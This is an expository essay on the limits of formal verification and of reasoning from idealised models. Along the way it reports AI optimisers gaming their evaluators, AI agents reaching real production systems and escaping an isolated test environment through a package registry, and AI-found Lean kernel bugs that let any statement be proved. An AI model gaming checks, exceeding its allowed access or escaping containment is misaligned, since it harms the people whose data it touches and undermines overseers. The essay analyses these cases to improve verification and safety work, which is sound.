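Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of Lean's logic. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and however they found it. Engineers use similar tools to prove that software meets a specification, the formal statement of what a program has to do.

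Suppose an engineer specifies a sorting program by requiring that the numbers in its output never decrease. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith opened *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with a false alarm from October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. Smith argued that a so-called proof of correctness shows only that a program and a specification agree. People write both based on some model of the world, and the proof cannot show that the model is a good one. If the designers of a warning system don't account for the moon, their software can match its specification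 and still report an attack when the moon rises.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, credit Smith and apply his point to software that AI agents write. An agent revises a program (P) until an evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker, accepts that the program meets the written requirements (R) under a model of its environment (M). But the people who asked for the program want it to do what they intend (I) in the real world (W). The difference between R and I is the requirement gap, and the difference between M and W is the model gap.

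Tests also leave an evaluation gap, because a program can pass them and still violate R in some untested case that M allows. A sound proof closes this gap but not the other two.

Their main example is a key-value store, a database that saves each value under a name, or key, and uses the key to retrieve it. An AI optimiser made one about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test without storing the values. The benchmark generated its values by a fixed rule from a starting number, or seed. The program saved the seed and recomputed each value when the benchmark read it. A real client who saved an address under a key would have got back whatever the rule produced for that key.

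The requirement gap was that R had no rule that the program must keep the values its clients supplied. Few people would think to write this down, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't. The model gap was that M contained only predictable values, whereas real clients can store anything.

Fixing one gap leaves the other open. Suppose the developers add a requirement that the program return whatever value a client supplied, but keep the benchmark. The program still passes, because it does return the right value in every case that M allows. Somebody could even write a correct proof of this. If the developers instead switch to unpredictable values but leave R unchanged, the test is more realistic, but still no requirement forbids losing a client's data.

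The requirement gap alone can sometimes cause a failure. In another of their cases, an optimiser had to balance the load between the components of a language model known as experts, and it improved its score by sending no traffic to some of them.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in an open, changing world. People often recognise behaviour they reject more easily than they can state the rule it breaks, so R will leave things out. Any fuller description of W is another model that somebody has to compare with W. This argument is informal and applies only to open systems. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, R can specify the right answer for all 65,536 pairs of inputs, and M can include every pair. This closes both gaps for that property, but not for the circuit's speed or power consumption.

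The consequences can be serious when an AI agent acts on a false model of its environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in 2026 and found three in which its Claude models had reached the internet and got into the production systems of real organisations. The people running the test had told the models in the prompts that there was no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the test environment. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Krentsel and colleagues classify this partly as hallucination, because the models had evidence that the systems were real. But the false assumption came from the prompts.

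### Bugs in verified software

The best-known studies of verified software are from before AI agents wrote much code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, and each came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code, tested it with simulated faults such as duplicated packets and interrupted disk writes, and reported what they found to the developers. They found 16 bugs:

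| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer connecting the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server removes its old saved data before safely writing the new copy, so a crash loses both |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool can accept an incorrect program if it receives a signal from the operating system |
| Specification | 2 | A proof still succeeds after someone disables the code that ignores repeated requests |
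| Implementation of the distributed protocols | 0 | |

The protocols, which keep the servers consistent with each other, are notoriously hard to implement, and even mature unverified systems have had many protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on a search that included protocol bugs and found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, so the proofs worked for the parts they covered.

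Most of the bugs came from mismatches between the formal model and the real system. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated over a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. One crash in Verdi occurred in code generated from the verified part, which ran out of stack memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover limits on stack memory.

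The specification bug in the table was disputed. Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's handling of duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. If a network delivered the same "add one" request twice, such a program could add two to a counter. IronFleet's developers already knew that the specification didn't cover duplicates. They replied that "linearizability", the property they had set out to prove, didn't include handling duplicates as they understood it. A user who relied on the word could have expected more than the proof established, as with "model" in the good regulator theorem.

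Three research prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed bugs. But their results are useful for deciding what to test. The 16 bugs clustered in a few hundred lines at the edges of the verified code, and a toolkit that tested mainly those edges could detect 13 of them.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang and colleagues, reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs in compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. The team found them by testing compilers on randomly generated programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that compiling a program preserves its behaviour. The faults they found in CompCert were in parts the proof didn't cover. One arose because the formal description of a PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction.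 After about six years of processor time, the team had found no case in which the verified part of CompCert produced wrong code.

The team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, published its proof in 2009 and listed the assumptions behind it. The proof covered 8,700 lines of C. The team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code, the boot code and the management of the processor's caches worked correctly.

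Researchers have since proved some of these assumptions. By 2013, they had extended the seL4 proof to the compiled machine code, so it no longer relied on the compiler being correct. CompCert's developers have also verified its parser. But researchers cannot prove every assumption. However much an engineer proves about a formal description of a processor, somebody still has to check that the chip behaves as described.

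Most of the bugs that Fonseca's team found were accidents and caused harm only when a packet was lost or a server crashed. An AI coding agent, however, may revise a program thousands of times against the same evaluator, so it is much more likely to find an omission in R or M that allows a higher score. Agents can also write proofs along with their code, although Krentsel and colleagues say that generating correct code for large, complex specifications is still an open research problem.

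AI systems can search for flaws in proof checkers. According to Kang and Kim, an OpenAI system helped find a bug in Lean's kernel that version 4.32.1 fixed, and AI testing then found three more, which version 4.34.0 fixed. An agent turned one of these into two separate ways of proving a contradiction. In Lean's logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement.

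### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 from an online collection of Paul Erdős's questions to Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic. Aristotle found a proof within hours, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers, called bases. Each base d is at least 3, and the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Erdős asked whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

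The question has a short answer as Erdős worded it in two of his papers. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the ordered list of powers begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, with a 1 for each base. By Brown's criterion, every whole number is a sum of entries from such a list if each entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it. For any entry x, the powers of a base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, these sums add up to at least x − 1, so the list meets the criterion.

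The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős posed the problem in three papers but left out a crucial hypothesis in two of them. In the harder version, the bases have no common factor, and the sums may not use 1 or any power with an exponent below a chosen minimum. Without the ones, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins with 3, so it fails the criterion, and 5, 6 and 8 are not sums of its entries. Aristotle's proof does not show whether every large enough number is still such a sum.

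Neither Lean nor Aristotle made a logical error. The proof established the easier statement, and people could mistake it for a solution of the harder one because both had the same problem number. Krentsel and colleagues describe a safeguard for translating conjectures into formal language, in which researchers independently produce several translations and check whether they are logically equivalent. This can catch an error in one translation, but it wouldn't have helped here because the hypothesis was already missing from the text being translated.

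The same issue arises on a larger scale in OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026. OpenAI had given an unreleased AI system roughly 4,000 problems. Kang and Kim report that by 9 October the published collection held 719 manuscripts, many with Lean versions. OpenAI says in its notes that some results are not formalised, that some of these could have issues, and that two results did not follow its usual production procedure.

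Readers of a formalised result can leave the argument to Lean, but they still have to check the statement and its definitions. One formalised statement is that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, is never zero where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is the stronger claim that this holds above 1/2. Before relying on the Lean version, a number theorist would need to confirm that it defines the function and the region correctly. OpenAI's catalogue of formalisations lists its own review status as unchecked.

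When engineers turn a requirement into something a computer can check, the formal version may not capture the original. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, separates this problem from the question of whether the verifier is sound. In Tan's case study, an AI system wrote a program that generated the design of an aircraft wing spar, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses also looked acceptable, but there wasn't enough evidence that they would stay the same if the calculation divided the spar into smaller pieces, so Tan's procedure left the decision to engineering judgement.

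### AI systems with safety guarantees

Some researchers hope to use proofs to guarantee that powerful AI systems are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The specification for a medical research AI, for example, might limit how harmful the molecules that the AI identifies can be.

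They argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate on similar roads is probably below one in a million miles. But if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. The failure rate is now below 0.4% per decade, and they attribute the improvement to a deeper theoretical understanding.

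The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes how researchers extracted a Python program from a network that had learned to add, and proved that the program works for all numbers, including those not used in training. The speaker calls this a toy example. It is also unusually easy to specify, because the proof needs no facts about the outside world and everyone agrees on what addition is, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of harm.

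Critics mostly doubt that anyone can build the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would need very accurate data about the initial conditions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that proposals requiring a model of human biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

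Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection and give three replies. The first is that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model produces a weaker guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 1,000, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps would need an ε of about one in 100,000. The guarantee now accounts for uncertainty in the model, but it depends on ε, which somebody has to estimate from evidence about the world.

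Their second reply is that the worst scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate enough world models must be possible too. This is partly persuasive, but verification is the harder task. An AI system could cause a disaster with a single plan that avoids everything it can't predict, whereas a verifier has to exclude every harmful plan, including those that depend on parts of biology or human behaviour that nobody understands well.

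A verifier can get around some of this ignorance by allowing for a wide range of possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a model that lists a set of things people might do, instead of predicting what they will do, and requiring the AI system to be safe for all of them. The guarantee then holds as long as people's real behaviour is in the set. But a wide set can rule out useful actions. If pedestrians might step in front of a car at any moment, the car can be certain never to hit one only if it hardly moves.

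The third reply is that the objection applies to every approach to AI safety, because they all depend on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. A world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that testing avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that a guarantee based on such a model would be strong enough to rely on. Defenders and critics of guaranteed safe AI could agree about the logic and still disagree about how much of the world anyone can model well enough.

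They also agree more than the talks' titles suggest. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to build verified software tools, but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells, which researchers have to learn from observation.

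### What any safety proof depends on

Kang and Kim list four conditions that a proof of safety needs before it guarantees that the deployed system is safe:

- The verifier is sound, so it accepts only real proofs.
- The theory in which the proof takes place is consistent, so it doesn't prove any contradictions.
- The mathematical definitions are adequate, so the formal statement of safety means what people mean by safety.
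- The schema is adequate. The schema is what links the symbols of the model to the deployed system, for example by fixing which of its channels count as inputs.

The proof relies on all four conditions but does not establish any of them. The bugs in Lean's kernel violated the first condition. The third corresponds to the requirement gap, and the fourth to the model gap.

A theory can be consistent without being right about everything, but consistency is enough to keep it from proving a false statement that no input ever makes a program do harm. If such a statement is false, some input makes the program do harm after a finite number of steps. The theory can prove this by following the run step by step, so it would contradict itself if it also proved the safety statement. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory strong enough for such proofs can't prove its own consistency.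 However, logicians have studied the standard theories for about a century, and every safety proof in the same theory relies on the same assumption that the theory is consistent.

The schema needs checking for each deployed system. Before the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had tested and validated its isolated environment. Kang and Kim say the testers treated the package registry as a way to fetch software packages, when it could also be made to send requests to other servers. Even a valid proof that the environment was safe as the testers had modelled it would not have stopped the agents from escaping.

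The fourth condition applies to software but not to mathematics, because mathematical objects such as the zeta function are not deployed. The condition can also stop holding after deployment. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor, then crashes when a driver update reduces the memory available to it.

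## What can be learned from a model with false assumptions

If people applied formal results only where every premise held exactly, surveyors could not use Euclidean geometry, nor engineers most of physics. Nearly every useful model contains idealisations, so its users need a way to tell which false premises matter. Economists, biologists and climate scientists have argued about this for decades and given quite different answers.

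### Judging a model by its predictions

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by whether it predicts well enough for the purpose at hand, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. For example, an object dropped from rest in a vacuum falls ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. A compact ball dropped from a roof falls through air, but the formula still works. For a 100-foot drop it gives 2.5 seconds, which is very nearly right.

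The formula for a body falling in a vacuum fails badly for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. By the formula, this ball should be moving at 800 feet per second after its first 10,000 feet and still be speeding up, but a real ball reaches its top speed well before it lands. The air is thinner at that height, so the assumption of a vacuum is closer to the truth for this ball than for one dropped from a roof. Friedman concludes that we have to test where a formula works, because we can't find out by measuring how false its assumptions are.

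Friedman treats human behaviour in the same way, with an example from a paper he wrote with Savage. We could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by assuming that he works out the angles with complicated mathematics. The player doesn't do this, but he wouldn't be an expert if his shots differed from the ones the mathematics would give. Friedman thinks economists can likewise assume that firms maximise their expected profits.

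This is convincing when there are many predictions to check, but it offers little help when nobody can check them yet. Suppose people had only dropped compact balls, and somebody asked how long a feather would take to fall. The formula would have a perfect record. To see that it might fail for the feather, she would have to know that it works for balls because air resistance is small compared with their weight, so she would have to examine the assumption of a vacuum. People who apply theorems to AI systems that nobody has built have to examine the theorems' assumptions for the same reason.

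Friedman's partial answer is that a theory covering many kinds of case can gain indirect support from its successes elsewhere. A theory of decision that predicted the behaviour of today's AI systems would therefore have some support when applied to later ones, but someone would still have to argue that the later systems are similar enough. It is also unclear how far Friedman would apply his own rule. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds Friedman's essay so ambiguous and inconsistent that readers can build several different positions from it.

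### A city on a checkerboard

Some of the most admired models in economics don't make precise predictions. In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) asks what anyone learns from them, and one of his two main examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation.

In one model, pennies and dimes scattered over an 8 × 8 grid stand for households from two groups, with some squares left empty. A household is content if at least a third of its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares belong to its own group. Each discontented household moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and the process continues until no household needs to move.

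Suppose three of a penny's eight neighbours are pennies. That is 37.5%, so it stays. If one of those three moves away, only two of the remaining seven match, or 29%, so the penny moves too, which may leave other pennies with too few matching neighbours. Chains of moves like this usually leave the coins in sharply separated blocks. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result. Yet a mixed city could satisfy everybody, because if the coins filled the board in alternating colours, like a chessboard, every coin would have enough matching neighbours to stay.

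Sugden points out that the deduction is only about coins on a grid. The statement that people would separate if they lived on a checkerboard, came in two types and followed these rules is a theorem, and it says nothing about Chicago. He describes three ways in which a reader might get from the model to a real city:

- Explanation: mild preferences cause segregation in the model, and real cities have both, so the preferences probably cause the segregation there too.
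- Prediction: mild preferences cause segregation in the model, and people in a real city have them, so we should expect segregation.
- Abduction: mild preferences cause segregation in the model, and a real city is segregated, so its people probably have such preferences.

All three require an inductive leap. Sugden compares it to observing segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit and expecting it in Cleveland. If we can reason from one real city to another, he asks, why not from an imaginary one? He thinks we can be more confident when the model describes a world that could have been real. Its assumptions should fit together and match what we know about how people behave. The details can be invented, as a novelist has to give her hero some name and age.

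Hoyningen-Huene (2018), in *Sugden on Economic Models*, questions whether this step is inductive, since it depends on a similarity between two worlds. Mäki reads the checkerboard differently, as a device that removes zoning, collective action and big differences in income, leaving only the link between preferences and housing patterns. Sugden doubts that anyone could turn a real city such as Norwich into a checkerboard by removing things from it.

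Sugden's own discussion of the model shows how credibility can mislead. He writes that segregation emerges however mild the preference is, as long as people aren't completely indifferent. But suppose each coin stays put if at least one in eight of its neighbours matches it. In a random half-and-half city, a coin with eight neighbours then has a 1 in 256 chance of having to move, compared with 37 in 256 under the one-third rule. A coin that moves under the milder rule had no matching neighbours, so no other coin loses a match when it leaves, and a coin with at least one match never has to move. After a few moves the city is almost as mixed as it was at the start.

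Using the model to explain actual segregation is also risky because segregation can have several causes. Landlords and lenders in American cities discriminated, and the model can't show how much of the segregation they caused. Schelling claims less than Sugden does. He says such exercises can discredit notions that begin with "It stands to reason that". On the checkerboard, sharp segregation arises without strong prejudice or deliberate policy, so anyone who thinks it must come from one of them has to explain that result.

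### Rigour and relevance

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has long thought it unfair to criticise economists simply for making unrealistic assumptions. Her paper *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2009) compares models to Galilean experiments, which remove other influences to find out what one cause does alone. A physicist who rolls a ball down a very smooth slope isn't claiming that the world has no friction.

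But many assumptions in economic models add structure rather than remove factors. Economists have few general principles to reason from, so they need the added structure to derive a conclusion, and the conclusion may depend on it. Even a rigorous derivation can then show little about what the cause does elsewhere.

Sugden's other example, the economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, illustrates this. Each seller knows the quality of his car, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and any car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price p, only owners of cars worth p or less will sell, so the average quality on sale is p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 0.75p, which is less than the price. So no cars are sold at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its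 owner.

Akerlof wanted readers to draw a much more general conclusion, which Sugden suggests is roughly that, other things being equal, trade in any market falls as information becomes more unequal. But suppose the worst car has a quality of a instead of 0. The average quality on sale at price p is then (a + p)/2, and buyers will pay p if p is at most 3a.

| Quality of the worst car | Largest share of cars that can be sold |
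|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.2 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | All |

In the last row, unequal information doesn't reduce trade. The mathematics is equally rigorous in every row, and only evidence about real cars could show which row a real market resembles. Sugden notes that Akerlof's paper contains almost no such evidence. Cartwright (2025), in *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?*, quotes a description of economics in which economists must derive behaviour from strict maximisation and may not argue by example. Economists who followed those rules would have trouble telling which row fits a real market.

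*Models in Economics Are Not (Always) Nomological Machines* replies that Cartwright misjudges what many models are for. Economists don't always use them to isolate a cause, and a good model may simply improve our knowledge of possible worlds. This is a reasonable defence of Akerlof's mathematics, but it doesn't help somebody who cites his model to explain why used cars are cheap in a particular town.

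### Which assumptions do the work?

Changing the quality of the worst car is a small example of robustness analysis, which researchers also applied to the off-switch game by varying how reliable the human was. The biologist Richard Levins defended this method in 1966. He advised treating a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" if the models lead to similar results (quoted in Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen, 2023).

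The philosopher Michael Weisberg later described the method in more detail. The modeller first builds several models of the same thing and looks for a result that they share. She then identifies the core, the assumptions common to the models that produce the result. This lets her claim that if the core holds and nothing interferes, the result follows. Finally, she looks for changes that stop the result from following.

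Weisberg's main example is about predators and their prey. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators. In the basic model, prey grow at the rate rV − aVP, where r is their natural growth rate and a measures how often predators catch them. Predators grow at the rate eVP − mP, where e measures how well they turn food into offspring and m is their death rate. Both populations stay constant when V = m/e and P = r/a.

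Take r = 0.5, a = 0.01, e = 0.001 and m = 0.2, which gives 200 prey and 50 predators. A farmer now sprays a poison that kills both, which lowers r to 0.4 and raises m to 0.3. The new balance is 300 prey and 40 predators, so if the prey are pests, spraying has made things worse. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows how far to trust this:

| Model | Prey, before and after spraying | Predators, before and after | Prey per predator |
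|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 200 → 300 | 50 → 40 | 4 → 7.5 |
| Prey have limited food | 200 → 300 | 40 → 25 | 5 → 12 |
| Predators compete with one another | 1,200 → 1,100 | 50 → 40 | 24 → 27.5 |
| Prey have limited food, and predators live on something else | 600 → 440 | 20 → 18 | 30 → 24.4 |

(Limited food means that prey stop growing at 1,000 even without predators. Competition adds 0.02 to the predators' death rate for each predator. In the last row, the poison kills a tenth of the predators.)

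The assumption that prey have unlimited food only makes the derivation easier, because both results hold without it. The assumption that predators don't compete is more important. Without it, spraying reduces the number of prey, though it still raises the number of prey per predator. That second result fails only in the last row, where the predators don't depend on the prey, so their dependence is part of the core. There is also some evidence for the second result from outside the mathematics. Vito Volterra developed the basic model in the 1920s to explain why predators made up a larger share of Adriatic catches after the First World War had interrupted fishing. Fishing affects fish much as the poison affects pests.

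Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that economists are doing robustness analysis when they refine their models, and that it gives them real knowledge. But Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober had already concluded in 1993 that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition", as Bycroft (2010) reports in *Going Outside the Model*.

Orzack and Sober point out that if we knew that one of the models was true, any result they all shared would also be true. Usually we know that all of them are false, so they may agree because they share a false premise. For example, all four models in the table assume that the animals are evenly mixed in one place. If prey can hide where predators seldom go, we can't tell from the table what spraying would do, and adding a fifth model with the same assumption wouldn't help.

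Defenders reply that the evidence comes from observing that the core assumptions hold, or from checking other results they produce, and not from agreement between models itself. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* argues that robustness analysis can strengthen the link between the core assumptions and the result by showing that the result doesn't depend on the other assumptions. Evidence for the core assumptions then supports the result as well.

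A hypothetical example shows how much this reply achieves. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a result is genuine, a 20% chance that it comes from assumptions she can vary, and a 30% chance that it comes from a false premise in all her models. If the result survives every variation, she can rule out the 20%, and her confidence rises to 50/80, or 62.5%. It will stay there however many more models she builds with the same premise. In this example, the analysis is worth doing, but Orzack and Sober are right that it can't rule out a false premise shared by all the models. Harris writes in *Epistemic value of independent lies* that philosophers still disagree about whether Levins's slogan is true.

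### Two ways out of model-land

Someone eventually has to compare the models with the world. Thompson and Smith are physicists who have worked on forecasts of weather, energy demand and humanitarian crises. In *Escape from model-land* (2019), they use "model-land" to mean the place where people test models only against other models. Everything there is well defined, and theorems apply. People who stay too long start to treat the share of simulations in which something happens as its real probability, and to assume that anything missing from the simulations can't happen.

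Models often leave out something that later proves important. Thompson and Smith mention the models that central banks used before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which had no financial sector and so may never have shown that a banking collapse was possible. Adding the missing part after each surprise doesn't produce a model that people can trust to predict the next one.

A model that is only slightly wrong can give very wrong answers. If every error in a system doubles each day, an error of one part in a thousand in the starting conditions will grow to about the size of the whole system in ten days. Forecasters deal with this by running the model from many slightly different starting points. But this won't reveal an error in the equations, because every run uses the same ones. If the equations are slightly wrong, even a run from a perfect starting point will contain a new error after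 the first day, and that error will double too.

How to get out of model-land depends on the task. Predicting tomorrow's weather or the closing price of oil is "weather-like" because the same model can be used for hundreds of forecasts, and people soon learn how each one turned out. For these tasks, people can get out by continually testing the model on cases that nobody used to build it. The tests show when to use the model and when to ignore it. For example, a detailed weather simulation run a year ahead is less informative than a list of past temperatures for that date.

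In a "climate-like" task there may be only one forecast, or the outcome may arrive long after people have replaced the model. Before the first nuclear test, for example, physicists had to calculate whether a bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and they couldn't check the answer with repeated trials. In such cases, experts can judge how the model relates to reality and state its known limitations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) did this in 2013 for global temperature in 2100. Its experts took the range that contained 90% of the model results and judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within it.

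Nobody can check the two-thirds figure until 2100, so the second way out is much less secure than the first. It is still better than accepting the 90% figure, which amounts to an expert judgement that the models are perfect. The IPCC's experts could also compare their models with the past climate. Using theorems about ideal agents to forecast the behaviour of very advanced AI systems is similar to forecasting the climate, but with a much shorter record to check against.

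### The rocket and the Moon

Some models can't help with a question at all, and we can recognise this without any data. In an example from the AI safety researcher Vojtěch Kovařík, Alice builds a rocket that can't steer, points it at the Moon, and expects it to land there. Bob thinks it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives.

To assess Bob's argument, they could draw a flat picture in which the Moon moves along a straight line. This is wrong about gravity, the shape of the orbit and the number of dimensions, but it is good enough. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away and moves at roughly 1 kilometre per second. A rocket averaging 11 kilometres per second takes nearly ten hours to get there, and in that time the Moon moves about ten times its own width. Alice's rocket would have to average more than about 225 kilometres per second to hit it, so Bob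 is right.

Now suppose they use an accurate model of the rocket in which the Moon stands still. The rocket hits the Moon every time, but this doesn't answer Bob's argument, which relies on the Moon's movement. Under Kovařík's test, a model can't be used to directly assess an argument if it leaves out a process that the argument relies on. Passing the test isn't enough, because a model in which the Moon moves but has no size would pass and still couldn't show whether a fast rocket would hit. A model that fails the test also leaves open whether the rocket will miss, because it might miss for some other reason, such as exploding on the way.

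Kovařík applies the test to arguments that AI could cause human extinction. The ones he knows rely on processes such as these: it is hard to specify what people want, an AI system may find strategies that would never occur to us, and most large disruptions to our environment would be very bad for us. He says he knows of no formal models in AI that contain these processes, so basically all existing models are uninformative about the arguments. This applies to reassuring results as much as to alarming ones. For example, a proof that a model agent is harmless doesn't address worries about strategies the model can't represent.

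The models in earlier sections mostly support his point. In the waiting game, the modeler lists every option in advance, so the agent can't do anything surprising. Carey's version of the off-switch game includes a mistake in specifying what people want, but Carey put it there himself.

Kovařík allows that people can sometimes do better by splitting an argument into parts, and this weakens his conclusion considerably. For example, the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues refutes the claim that an AI system with exactly our goals would always let us switch it off. The game doesn't need to include surprising strategies, because the claim isn't about them. A small model can settle one step like this even if no model covers the whole argument.

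### When a false premise does no harm

Some alignment researchers defend theorems with imperfect assumptions as follows. Given a theorem of the form "if X, then this system is safe", anyone who is 95% sure of X should be at least 95% sure that the system is safe. So the theorem is useful whenever people can be more confident of X than they were of the system's safety. But X often includes an idealisation that everybody knows is false, and then this reasoning gives no support for the claim that the system is safe.

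One of these researchers suggests imagining a proof that assumes Newtonian physics and concludes that a program will accept correction. The assumption is false, but the proof could still be strong evidence for its conclusion. The program's behaviour depends on its instructions, and a computer that executes them correctly will produce the same behaviour whatever physics makes the chip work. In the language of robustness analysis, the Newtonian assumption only makes the derivation easier. The proof may also pass Kovařík's test, if the worry about the program doesn't depend on anything that Newtonian physics leaves out.

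Another researcher describes a team that proves its training method will produce an AI system that accepts correction. The proof assumes that training changes the system continuously, but real training changes it in small jumps. When the system reaches a point where it could develop in either of two directions, a jump takes it in the direction the equations rule out, and the result is a disaster. The system's safety depended on this idealisation, even though it looks more harmless than the one about Newton.

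Defenders answer that this team should have started with weaker assumptions and tested each theorem on real systems before building on it. They note that theorems about idealised computers usually apply to real ones with minor adjustments. The comparison is encouraging, but programmers can check a predicted running time in an afternoon. The team could run a similar check by training thousands of small systems with jumps of different sizes and comparing the results with its equations. This would show whether jump size matters in small systems, but the team would still need a reason to expect the same in a much larger one.

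## Recording the premises of a claim and allowing for their failure

To test an argument's premises, a reader has to know what they are and which conclusions depend on each one. Published arguments seldom make this easy, because an author may state an assumption once and rely on it thirty pages later. Logicians have a simple way to track these dependencies, which programmers have automated. Engineers, psychologists and intelligence analysts use looser methods for arguments that mix proofs with evidence and judgement.

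### Numbering the premises

In natural deduction, a proof starts from premises and applies one simple rule at a time. The philosopher Patrick Suppes published a version in 1957 in which each line lists the numbers of the premises it depends on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Deduction Systems in Logic*, he chose his rules because "they seemed close to ordinary informal reasoning." Lemmon's *Beginning Logic* (1965) uses the same method.

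A premise rests on itself, and a derived line rests on all the premises that support the lines used to derive it. Suppose lines 1, 2 and 3 are the premises "if P then Q", "if Q then R", and "P". Line 4 derives Q from lines 1 and 3, so it rests on premises 1 and 3. Line 5 derives R from lines 2 and 4, so it rests on premises 1, 2 and 3.

The method also works for informal arguments. Suppose some developers test AI agents in an isolated environment, which gets its software from a package registry. They have proved something about a model of the environment, and they argue from this that the agents can't harm outsiders:

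| Rests on | Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1) | In the model, the only link to the outside is a registry that delivers packages and does nothing else. | Premise |
| 1 | (2) | In the model, agents can't send requests to other servers. | From 1 |
| 3 | (3) | The real environment has no links that the model leaves out. | Bridge premise |
| 4 | (4) | The real registry does only what the registry in the model does. | Bridge premise |
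| 1, 3, 4 | (5) | In the real environment, agents can't send requests to other servers. | From 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | (6) | Agents could harm outsiders only by sending requests to other servers. | Premise |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | (7) | The agents can't harm outsiders. | From 5, 6 |

Suppose somebody discovers that the real registry can pass requests on to other servers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Premise 4 is then false, so the developers cross out every line with a 4 in the left-hand column, which are lines 4, 5 and 7. Line 2, the result about the model, is still proved, but it no longer supports any conclusion about the real environment. The developers can see this from the numbers without repeating the reasoning.

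The method doesn't test the premises. Lemmon's rules let anyone assume anything at any point, and he says the logician's job is to make sure conclusions follow from assumptions, "not to investigate their credentials."

### Truth maintenance

If one of a conclusion's premises fails, another argument may still support the conclusion. Suppose the developers also have a firewall that blocks every request from the environment to other servers, and call this premise 8. Premises 1, 3 and 4 together then support line 5, and premise 8 supports it independently.

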